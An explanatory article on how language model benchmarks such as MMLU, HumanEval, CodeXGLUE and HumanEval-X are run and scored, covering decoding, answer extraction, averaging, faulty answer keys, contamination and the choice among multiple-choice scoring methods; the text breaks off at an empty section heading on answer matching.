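# Measuring language models with MMLU, HumanEval, CodeXGLUE and HumanEval-X: what the tests measure, how they are scored, and how format changes the result

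## How a model's output becomes a benchmark score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems and a rule for marking a model's output. Researchers run the same benchmark on many models and publish one figure for each, usually a percentage, which readers take as a measure of knowledge or programming skill. Producing that figure takes a good deal of software and a number of decisions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, points out that different teams run the same task in different ways, and that their claims about which model is best do not reproduce.

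Four widely used benchmarks differ in the kind of input they give a model and the kind of output they require. MMLU goes from text to text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. HumanEval goes from text to code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presents its 164 handwritten problems, each describing a short Python function for the model to complete. The translation task in *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) goes from code to code, and its test set holds 1,000 matching pairs of Java and C# functions from open-source projects. HumanEval-X, from *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023), also has a code-to-code task. It adds versions of the HumanEval problems in four more languages, so a model can translate a solution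 between any two of the five. This grouping follows *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024), which reports results for the same models on all four benchmarks.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues' CodeGeeX model has a vocabulary of 52,224 tokens, some of which stand for runs of spaces because code uses so much indentation. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit.

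A setting in the software determines how it picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling first adjusts the probabilities using a number called the temperature, *T*, then draws a token at random according to the result. The adjustment makes each probability *p* proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), which sharpens the differences between tokens when *T* is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Suppose a prompt contains a four-option question and ends with "Answer:", and the model gives B a probability of 62%, A 21%, C 10% and D 4%, with the rest scattered over other tokens. Greedy decoding produces B every time. Sampling produces B about 62 times in 100 at *T* = 1, and about 87 times in 100 at *T* = 0.5.

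The best temperature depends on how many attempts the score allows. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models scored best at 0.2 with one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 with a hundred attempts when a single success was enough, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs. Temperature still affects recent models' scores, though not always by much. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model made 256 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics problems. It solved 58.25% of the problems at least once at temperature 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8.

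The probabilities have a second use, which needs no generated text at all. For a prompt *x* and a candidate answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the software can add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn:

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

If "carbon dioxide" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.05 and 0.9, the whole phrase has probability 0.045. The software repeats this calculation for every option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in detail in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They maintain lm-eval, a popular harness, which is software that builds the prompts, runs the model, reads the answers and computes the score. They also note that many commercial services do not provide token probabilities,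 so evaluators who test a model through one often have to work from generated text.

### Base models, chat templates and worked examples

A base model has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly begins with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Because the text has no natural end, the evaluator has to choose where to cut it. For code, Chen and colleagues cut the output at the first new line that began with, for instance, another function definition or a print statement.

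An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, usually on conversations in a fixed layout. A chat template puts each new request into that layout using special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. For example, one token marks the start of the user's turn and another the start of the assistant's. These tokens differ between model families. The experiments in *DUET* (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models identically worded questions, but the full inputs differed because each tokenizer has its own template. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the usual practice is to use plain text for base models and a chat template for instruction-tuned ones.

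Few-shot examples are solved items that the evaluator places in the prompt before the one to be answered. The term comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which distinguishes few-shot prompts from one-shot prompts, which contain a single example, and zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction. The examples do not change the model's weights, but they show it the form of the answer. This matters a great deal for a base model, which is likely to continue with a single letter after five questions that each end in one. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU, where the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with five examples and about 37.7% with none.

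### Two items, six steps

Here are two invented items, one in the style of MMLU and one in the style of HumanEval.

```
Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen   B. Nitrogen   C. Carbon dioxide   D. Argon
Key: B
```

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    """Return the second largest distinct value in the list."""

Test 1: second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
Test 2: second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3
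```

First, the evaluator chooses which of the benchmark's items to run. The benchmark supplies each item as a question with its answer key, or as the opening of a function with its tests. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, and a team short of computing time may run only a random thousand.

At step two, the harness inserts the item into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that all items share. The original MMLU template opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject and ends with "Answer:". For the coding item, a base model can receive the two opening lines and continue them. An instruction-tuned model more often gets a request to complete the function and put the result in a fenced code block, that is, between two lines of backticks. The evaluator chooses the wording, the number of few-shot examples and whether to apply a chat template. These choices interact.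 For example, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes turning each MMLU example into its own exchange between user and assistant, while other evaluators keep all the examples in one block of text.

In step three, the model produces its output. For the atmosphere question, the harness can record the probabilities of the four letters or let the model write a reply, such as "Nitrogen is the most abundant gas, so the answer is B." Both methods are in current use. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) tested base models on MMLU by comparing letter probabilities, with five examples and no chat template. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) compared option probabilities when the model answered at once and used written answers when it reasoned first. For the coding item, the model has to write its answer because the harness needs a program to run. Suppose it writes a sentence of explanation and then a code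 block whose only working line is `return sorted(numbers)[-2]`.

Step four, extraction, gets an answer from the output that the harness can mark. If the harness recorded letter probabilities, it takes the letter with the highest probability, a method known as letter scoring. If the model wrote a reply, an extraction rule has to find the answer in it. A rule that searches for "answer is" followed by a letter will find B in the reply above. A stricter rule that accepts only a final line of the form "Answer: B" will find nothing, and the harness will mark a correct reply wrong. The explanatory sentence in the coding reply also has to be removed, or Python will reject the whole reply. The LFM2 developers say they use their own harness because public ones have stricter parsers that may miss correct answers. That is plausible, but a developer also has an interest in a lenient parser, and the comparison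 is fair only if rival models get the same one. Publishing the extraction failure rate is probably the most useful thing an evaluator can do here. *On-Policy Self-Training* reports a rate of 0% for every model and benchmark. Without this information, as Biderman and colleagues observe, it is hard to separate a model's compliance with the format from the correctness of its answers.

In step five, the scoring function turns each extracted answer into a number. B matches the key, so the first item scores 1. The second item's program returns 7 on the first test, which is right, and 5 on the second, which is wrong because sorting the list does not remove the duplicate. HumanEval requires a program to pass every test, so this item scores 0. A rule that gave partial credit for each test passed would have scored it 0.5.

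Step six is to average the results, which can be done in more than one way when a benchmark's parts differ in size. If a model answers 80% of 100 questions correctly in one subject and 50% of 1,500 in another, averaging over all questions gives about 52%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 65%. The official MMLU script averages over questions. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging subject scores instead changes MMLU results by several percentage points, and that papers often omit which method they used. HumanEval isn't divided into subjects, but each of its 164 problems is worth about 0.6 percentage points.

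Steps two to four can distort the score far more than this when they do not fit together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the model's weights and a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions fixed and changed only how the score was obtained. Written answers with a chat template scored 77.2% with no examples and 75.2% with five. Option probabilities after a plain five-example prompt scored 75.8%. Using a chat template but reading the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring code assumed that the letter would come first. If a model tends to start its reply with anything else, the probabilities at that position carry little information about its answer. The low score cannot mean that the model lacked the knowledge, because the same weights scored 77.2% with written answers.

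### How many outputs would be correct

The two invented items differ most clearly at step five because the first has only one correct output, B, while the second has an unlimited number of correct programs. One program removes duplicates, sorts the values and takes the second-to-last, while another deletes the maximum and finds the maximum of what remains. Biderman and colleagues call the general difficulty the Key Problem. The same content can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two forms are equivalent are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators can have people or another model mark the outputs, but the usual scoring functions for these four benchmarks avoid both and fall into three broad kinds.

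Comparing a model's output with an answer key works when exactly one output is correct, which a benchmark can ensure by listing the options. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because they considered freely written text hard to evaluate and without a standard metric. This narrows the task, since the model only has to pick the answer from a list.

Scoring an output by its overlap with a reference suits tasks that have many acceptable outputs, most of them similar. BLEU, which was developed for translating human languages, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a known good one, and it gives partial credit. Correct code can differ from the reference, however. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the Java condition `!args.isEmpty()` becomes `args.Count > 0` in the C# reference. A translation with `args.Count != 0` would behave identically but overlap less with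 the reference. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for their own model's correct and incorrect HumanEval programs and found that the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

Running tests works when correct outputs are too varied to compare with a single reference, provided that a computer can check what they do. Any program that behaves correctly passes, however it is written. This takes more work, because someone has to write the tests and the evaluator has to run untrusted code safely. A faulty program can also pass if no test includes an input that exposes the fault. If the invented item had lacked its second test, the faulty program would have scored 1. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

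A benchmark can be scored in more than one way, so its name does not identify the scoring function behind a figure. Zheng and colleagues built HumanEval-X around tests to avoid measures like BLEU, and a version of CodeGeeX with extra training in translation passed those tests on 75.03% of its attempts at translating Java into Python. GPT-3.5 scored 69.8 on the same task when He and colleagues measured it with BLEU. The two numbers are on different scales, so they cannot be used to judge which model translates better.

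### Percentage points and relative change

Papers report the difference between two scores either in percentage points, which is one score minus the other, or as a relative change, which is that difference divided by the starting score. They often mix the two. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the largest GPT-3 model beat chance by almost 20 percentage points. The model scored 43.9% and chance was 25%, so the difference was 18.9 points, or a relative change of 76%.

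A relative change in score is larger when the starting score is low, so its size depends on which score is the starting point. In tests by He and colleagues, one version of GPT-4 scored 21.95% on HumanEval when the prompt was in JSON, a structured data format, and 76.2% when it was in plain text. The 54-point difference is a 247% rise from the JSON score or a 71% fall from the plain-text score. Their paper describes the rise as a boost of "over 300%", probably because 76.2 is 347% of 21.95.

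## What MMLU tests and what its scores can show

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU because earlier tests had become too easy for the best models. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, came out in 2018, and the best models passed its human baseline within a year. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, about as quickly. Both tested skill with language more than knowledge, although models by then were training on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books. The team wanted MMLU to measure what a model had learned from that text, so it has no large training set, and a model sees at most a few solved examples before answering.

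### Building the test

Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which universities use for postgraduate admissions, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects fall into humanities, social sciences, science and mathematics, and a mixed group that includes medicine and business. A few subjects appear at more than one level. Psychology, for example, has a high-school set and a professional set, and the professional set draws on practice questions for a licensing exam.

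Each subject has five development questions, which serve as the few-shot examples. Another 1,540 questions form a validation set for tuning settings, and 14,079 form the test set, with at least 100 per subject. (These figures add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total of 15,908.)

An easy item asks how many chromosomes a human body cell contains. The answer is 46, but the largest GPT-3 model chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. A professional-medicine item describes a man whose blood calcium is low after a surgeon removed his thyroid because of cancer and tied off several vessels in his neck to stop the bleeding. The model has to pick the damaged vessel that explains the low calcium. Answering correctly requires knowing that the parathyroid glands beside the thyroid regulate calcium and that a branch of the thyrocervical trunk supplies them with blood.

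### Chance, crowdworkers and experts

Random guessing scores 25%. Workers without specialist training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%.

The expert figure of 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate, not a measured score. For subjects taken from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an educated guess. The result estimates how a panel with one strong candidate for each subject would score, and probably no single person would come close to it. A model that scores 90% has matched that hypothetical panel at picking answers to exam questions, which is a much narrower ability than doing the experts' jobs.

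GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, above the crowdworkers, but its results varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). In the same paper, UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with only 11 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, after training on other question-answering datasets. This suggests that MMLU scores depend partly on practice at answering questions, as well as on knowledge.

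When scores are this uneven, the total depends on how much weight each subject gets, because the subjects differ greatly in size. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists the subject sizes for the copy of MMLU that lm-eval uses. Professional law has 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions, while ten subjects have exactly 100 each. Law therefore makes up 10.9% of an average over questions but only 1.8% of an average over subjects. If a model improves by 20 points in law alone, its MMLU score rises by 2.2 points when averaged over questions and by 0.4 points when averaged over subjects. GPT-3 was especially weak in law and in moral scenarios, the next largest subject with 895 questions, so averaging over questions probably lowered its total.

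### Wrong and ambiguous answers

Gema and colleagues also checked how many of the questions are faulty. Fourteen experts examined 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. For each one they judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the one marked correct in MMLU's answer key. They looked for the question's original source online or, if they couldn't find it, used textbooks, government websites and similar references. The labelled questions are available as a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

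"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, weighting subjects by their number of questions. Of all questions, an estimated 2.47% are unclear, 1.54% have more than one correct answer, 1.42% have the wrong answer marked as correct, 0.62% have no correct answer and 0.44% have unclear options. A few subjects have much higher error rates than the rest, while nine had no errors in the sample.

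| Subject | Test questions | Faulty, per 100 checked | Commonest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | Wrong key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | Wrong key (21) |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | Several correct answers (11) |
| Human sexuality | 131 | 17 | Unclear question (11) |

Many of the faults look like copying errors. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question was copied into option A while option D was dropped. One econometrics question refers to an equation 16 that appears nowhere. Other faults come from missing context, as in the law questions, which are based on US law but don't mention it.

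Law accounts for about 30% of all the estimated errors, because 18 of the 100 law questions checked were faulty and that rate was scaled up to all 1,534. Giving every subject equal weight lowers the overall error rate to 5.9%. Some labels are also a matter of judgement. Three annotators agreed almost perfectly about formal logic, but their agreement was only 0.67 on virology and 0.64 on human sexuality, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

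Still, the figure is probably about right, because a separate review found a similar one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed the easiest MMLU questions and had experts review the remaining 8,051. The experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions that were unusable for other reasons. Together, these make up 5.3% of the original 13,937 questions, not counting any faults in the easy questions that were removed.

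Because some MMLU questions are faulty, a model with perfect knowledge would score below 100%. It would score 93.5% if it missed every faulty question, but it would do better than that because it could often work out what an unclear question meant or happen to pick the keyed answer from two correct ones. If it missed all the questions with a wrong key, three-quarters of those with no correct answer, and half of the other faulty ones, it would score about 96%. These assumptions are rough, so a range of 95–97% seems reasonable. A score well above that range would be reason to suspect that the model had been exposed to the answer key.

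Gema and colleagues think they may see signs that models have memorised MMLU's answer key. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. But most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one correct answer, so a model can match the key without having memorised it.

The finding that faulty questions change the models' ranking should also be treated with caution. Llama 3.1 405B moves from 16th place in virology to first once the faulty questions are removed, but the 16th place is on a full leaderboard and the first place is among ten models. Only 43 sound questions remain, so each is worth 2.3 points. In human sexuality, GPT-4 drops from 91% to 43%, while one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro climbs from 40% to 95%. Removing 17% of the questions cannot produce changes that large, so an error in the scoring or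 data handling is more likely.

### Contamination

Faulty questions lower scores, while contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise them. Early evidence of contamination was weak. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that a model that had memorised questions would predict their wording unusually well and answer them correctly, but across GPT-3's subjects, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates, from 1,000 sampled questions, that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data, though nobody outside the company can check this. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) reports no pervasive word-for-word contamination in the public models it covers, and only a mild sign of it for MMLU.

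Later searches of web text found much more overlap. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut 1,000 MMLU questions into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in a corpus. The rate was 13.2% in the Pile, a training corpus from 2020, and 27.7% in DCLM-baseline, a larger and more heavily filtered one. In two crawls from early 2025 it was 13.5% and 9.0%. HumanEval's rate was below 1% in all four. Students collected MMLU's questions from public websites, so some of this overlap probably comes from the original pages rather than from copies of the benchmark.

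Filtering web pages for quality seems to make leaked test questions more common in training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, finds 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OLMo-2's developers used a classifier to select high-quality web pages. When the Gaperon team hid 15 MMLU questions among about 100,000 documents, that classifier ranked all 15 in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of pages would make any leaked question about 20 times as common in the remaining data.

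It is harder to establish how much this raises scores. Ten models in *Gaperon* scored between 3.8 and 8.5 points higher on the questions found in OLMo-2's data than on the others. If memorisation explained the whole gap, it would add roughly one to two points to a model's overall score. But OLMo-2's own gap was 6.2 points, in the middle of the range, so those questions may just be easier.

However, exact searches miss reworded copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports such copies of questions from major reasoning benchmarks in the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the same family. Training on these copies can raise accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark but improves results on related benchmarks very little. Nobody knows how many points this adds to MMLU scores.

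Another approach is to test the model's memory directly. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions, told the model which option was right, and asked it to supply the missing text. Five of the six models reproduced the text exactly in 13–21% of cases. This is fairly strong evidence of exposure to the questions, because a question rarely determines the wording of its wrong options. Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it includes cases where a model filled in a single missing word, which it can often do just by knowing English well.

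The same paper reports that accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points when the researchers paraphrased 100 questions. But GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original wording. That low score looks more like a failure to read the model's answers during scoring than a lack of knowledge.

Using new questions avoids the need to detect leaks, but the scores are hard to compare with MMLU scores if the new questions differ in difficulty. For *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,000 questions from a wide range of websites, reworded them, shuffled the options and kept half of the questions private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the private half and 88.0% on MMLU, a drop of 14.6 points. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, dropped 13.2 points. These drops do not measure contamination, because the team also deliberately chose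 harder questions and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices".

### Saturation and MMLU-Pro

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. More than a year later, according to Wang and colleagues, the leading models were still at 86–87%. GPT-4o improved on its predecessor by over 10 points on a mathematics benchmark but by only about one point on MMLU. MMLU is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to separate them. Because that ceiling is about 96% and leaked questions may add a couple of points to a score, a one-point lead at this level is poor evidence that one model knows more than another, even before allowing for sampling error.

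Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to spread models' scores out again. They ran eight small models on MMLU and discarded every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which removed 42% of the total. They added harder science and mathematics questions from other sources and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options. Experts then reviewed the answers, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag options marked wrong that might be correct. The test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Most questions have ten options and the average is 9.47, so guessing scores about 11%.

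As intended, MMLU-Pro separated GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo more than MMLU did. They were about two points apart on MMLU, at 88.7% and 86.5%, and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, at 72.6% and 63.7%. GPT-4o gained 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro by writing out its reasoning before answering, but only 1.5 on MMLU, where the smaller Llama-3-8B lost 3.9 points by doing the same. A high MMLU-Pro score therefore reflects multi-step reasoning much more than a high MMLU score does.

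Scores on MMLU-Pro also depend less on the prompt. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by 4–5 points on MMLU, with a maximum of 10.98, and by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, with a maximum of 3.74. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that MMLU-Pro is more robust, and they may be right. But they changed the number of options, the difficulty and the quality of the questions together, so the comparison can't show which change made the scores steadier.

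MMLU-Pro still has MMLU's other problems. Gema and colleagues note that it keeps some of the original errors, and Xu and colleagues found 16.2% of its questions in DCLM-baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies the hidden-option test to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models recovered missing options more often for MMLU-Pro's machine-learning questions than for newly generated ones.

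### Where MMLU stands in 2026

Recent release pages for large models highlight other tests. In July, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) charted the company's model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines; and IFBench, which tests instruction following. In November, the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) put agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps) first, followed by vision and knowledge work.

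Independent evaluators have also moved toward harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 29% on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, 25% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These scores leave far more room for improvement than MMLU scores do.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, a newer knowledge test, rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones, so a model can do better by declining to answer. Between two generations of the Inkling Small model, the share of questions attempted fell from 77% to 53% while accuracy rose from 32% to 34%. MMLU could not measure that improvement in caution because it does not penalise wrong guesses. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an AA-Omniscience score of −2 for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, ahead of the larger Qwen3.8 27B at −6, and counted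 knowledge among the smaller model's relative strengths.

MMLU remains useful in research on smaller models, whose scores still vary widely. In *Gaperon*'s comparison of instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, scores ranged from about 25% to 82%. Among the smallest, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 60.4%, while three others scored within a percentage point of chance, so the test can't rank those three against each other.

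MMLU also works well for comparing versions of one model, because wrong answer keys affect both versions alike and leaked questions often do too. When the Gaperon team compared two learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, the higher rate raised the HumanEval score from 28.7% to 37.2%, while the MMLU score fell only from 53.0% to 52.6%. MMLU is also suitable for comparing a model with a compressed version, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory, and for comparing checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, offers checkpoints for five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A model at the lower end of that range may stay near 25% on MMLU for much of its training, even while it is learning.

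## Choosing how to score a multiple-choice answer

A weak model's margin above the 25% guessing level can depend on how the harness scores its answers. Hugging Face's 2023 analysis *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives two MMLU scores for GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, using the same weights and questions. The model scored 26.2% when the harness compared the probabilities of the four letters and 33.3% when it compared those of the full answers.

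### Five ways to mark one question

Hendrycks and colleagues used letter scoring, which compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D right after a prompt that lists the options. In an example from Hugging Face, the model's most probable next word was "Zygote", but it still earned the point because the correct letter was more probable than the other three.

Many tokenizers have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space before it, so the harness has to look up the right one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that handling the space differently changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed the ranking of some models, according to *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Mind the Gap* recommends treating the space as part of the letter's token.

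Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the log-probabilities of the options' texts. The harness divides each option's total log-probability by the option's length, because every extra token lowers the total. The name comes from *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024).

Cloze scoring removes the list of options. The harness places each answer *a* directly after the question *q*, as if it were the only possible continuation, and compares the results. There are three common versions:

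- raw: log P(*a* | *q*)
- length-normalised: log P(*a* | *q*) divided by the number of tokens or characters in *a*
- pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(*a* | *q*) − log P(*a*)

PMI measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, which corrects for phrases that are common everywhere.

In generate-and-parse, the model writes a reply and an extraction rule finds the chosen letter in it. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, works this way. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes prompting each model to write the letter itself, with the same five examples per subject for all models.

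In answer matching, the model also writes a reply, but it sees only the question, without the answer choices. A second model then decides whether the reply means the same thing as the keyed answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for this method.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What causes the seasons on Earth?" and the key is B. The table gives invented log-probabilities from a single model.

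| Option | Tokens | Letter | Text, options shown | Text, options hidden | Text with no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Its changing distance from the Sun | 6 | −0.8 | −5.4 | −9.0 | −15.0 |
| B. The tilt of its axis | 5 | −1.1 | −3.0 | −10.0 | −17.5 |
| C. Sunspots | 2 | −2.3 | −2.8 | −7.0 | −11.0 |
| D. The gravity of the Moon | 5 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −17.0 |

Letter scoring gives A, which has a probability of 45%, compared with 33% for B. Hybrid scoring gives B, the correct answer, because its log-probability per token is −0.6, compared with −0.9 for A. The prompt is the same in both cases.

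Raw cloze scoring gives C, mainly because "Sunspots" is so short. Dividing by the number of tokens gives A, which scores −1.5 per token against −2.0 for B. Long answers can do well on this measure because their first words often make their last words easy to predict. PMI gives B, because the question raises B's log-probability by 7.5 and A's by only 6.0.

If the model writes a reply, it might explain the tilt of the axis and finish with "The answer is B", which an extraction rule can find. If the prompt omits the options, the model might write "axial tilt", which a second model should accept as a match.

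Differences like these add up over a whole benchmark. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested a small English model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 71.6% with raw log-probabilities, 66.6% after division by characters, 65.7% after division by tokens and 61.2% with PMI. A report that gives a cloze score without naming the normalisation therefore omits a choice that changed this model's score by up to 10.4 points.

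### The wording of the options

Methods that compare answer texts also depend on how the benchmark words its answers. Even if a model has learned that a mineral's streak identifies it, the model may give "drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" a much lower probability than "streak test".

Janeiro and colleagues measured this effect by training pairs of models, one on English text and the other on a Spanish machine translation of it. When each model was tested on MMLU in its training language, the English models scored higher by 2.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 3.8 at 3 billion and 3.4 at 8 billion.

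The team's remedy, ParaEval, uses another language model to write about five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. The harness scores each option by its most probable version:

score(*aᵢ*) = maxⱼ log P(*aᵢ*⁽ʲ⁾ | *q*)

Here *aᵢ*⁽ʲ⁾ is the *j*th version of option *i*, including the original. With ParaEval, the gap on MMLU shrank to between 0.4 and 0.5 points at all three sizes.

A gap between languages could also come from translation errors, so the team's English-only comparison is more convincing. They trained another English model on text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points below the original model on ARC-Easy with raw log-probabilities, but only 0.1 points below with ParaEval. They also report that paraphrasing only the correct answers raised one model's accuracy by about 8 points. This is weaker evidence because they used the most probable paraphrase, which automatically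 favours the correct option.

### What speaks for each method

| Method | Work per question | Needs token probabilities | Model can reason first | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | One pass over the prompt | Yes | Not normally | 25% |
| Hybrid or cloze | One pass per option | Yes | Not normally | 25% |
| Generate-and-parse | A written reply | No | Yes | 25%, less unreadable replies |
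| Answer matching | A written reply and a short check | No | Yes | Close to 0% |

Letter scoring takes the least compute, which matters to a team that tests hundreds of checkpoints during training. Scoring written replies takes much more, but it is often the only choice for a commercial model, and it suits models that reason before answering. A harness that scored only the first token would miss GPT-4o's 19-point gain on MMLU-Pro from written reasoning.

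For a weak base model, cloze scoring is usually the best choice. It requires the model to continue a text, as it learned to do, whereas letter scoring also requires it to match each letter to an option. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) provide cloze prompts for base models and prompts with listed options for instruction-tuned ones in *FIN-bench-v2*, a set of Finnish benchmarks. Even so, they dropped the Finnish version of MMLU because it failed their checks for a clear and stable signal in 2.15-billion-parameter models.

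A model that guesses on MMLU's four-option questions has an expected score of 25%. If the extraction rule cannot read a fifth of its replies, that falls to 20%, so a score below 25% may only reflect bad formatting. A model can also score above chance without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone, and it reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where they put chance at 10%. This shows that the options contain clues, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without this training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

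When a model writes out its reply, the length limit and the rule for extracting the answer can also distort its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested both on 1,319 school mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, because 59.2% of its replies hit the limit and many stopped before the answer. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. In a separate experiment, three extraction rules gave scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37% on the same replies. The lowest-scoring rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

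Finding the chosen letter in a reply is easier than finding the right number in a calculation, but a reply can still mention several letters. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first apply a fixed rule. If it finds no clear answer or several conflicting ones, they use a panel of three language models. The automatic marks agreed with human graders on 95.33% of a sample of 200 replies across all their question formats, including open-ended ones. This is a sensible compromise because the rule takes little compute and is repeatable, and the panel handles only the difficult replies.

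### How well answer matching works

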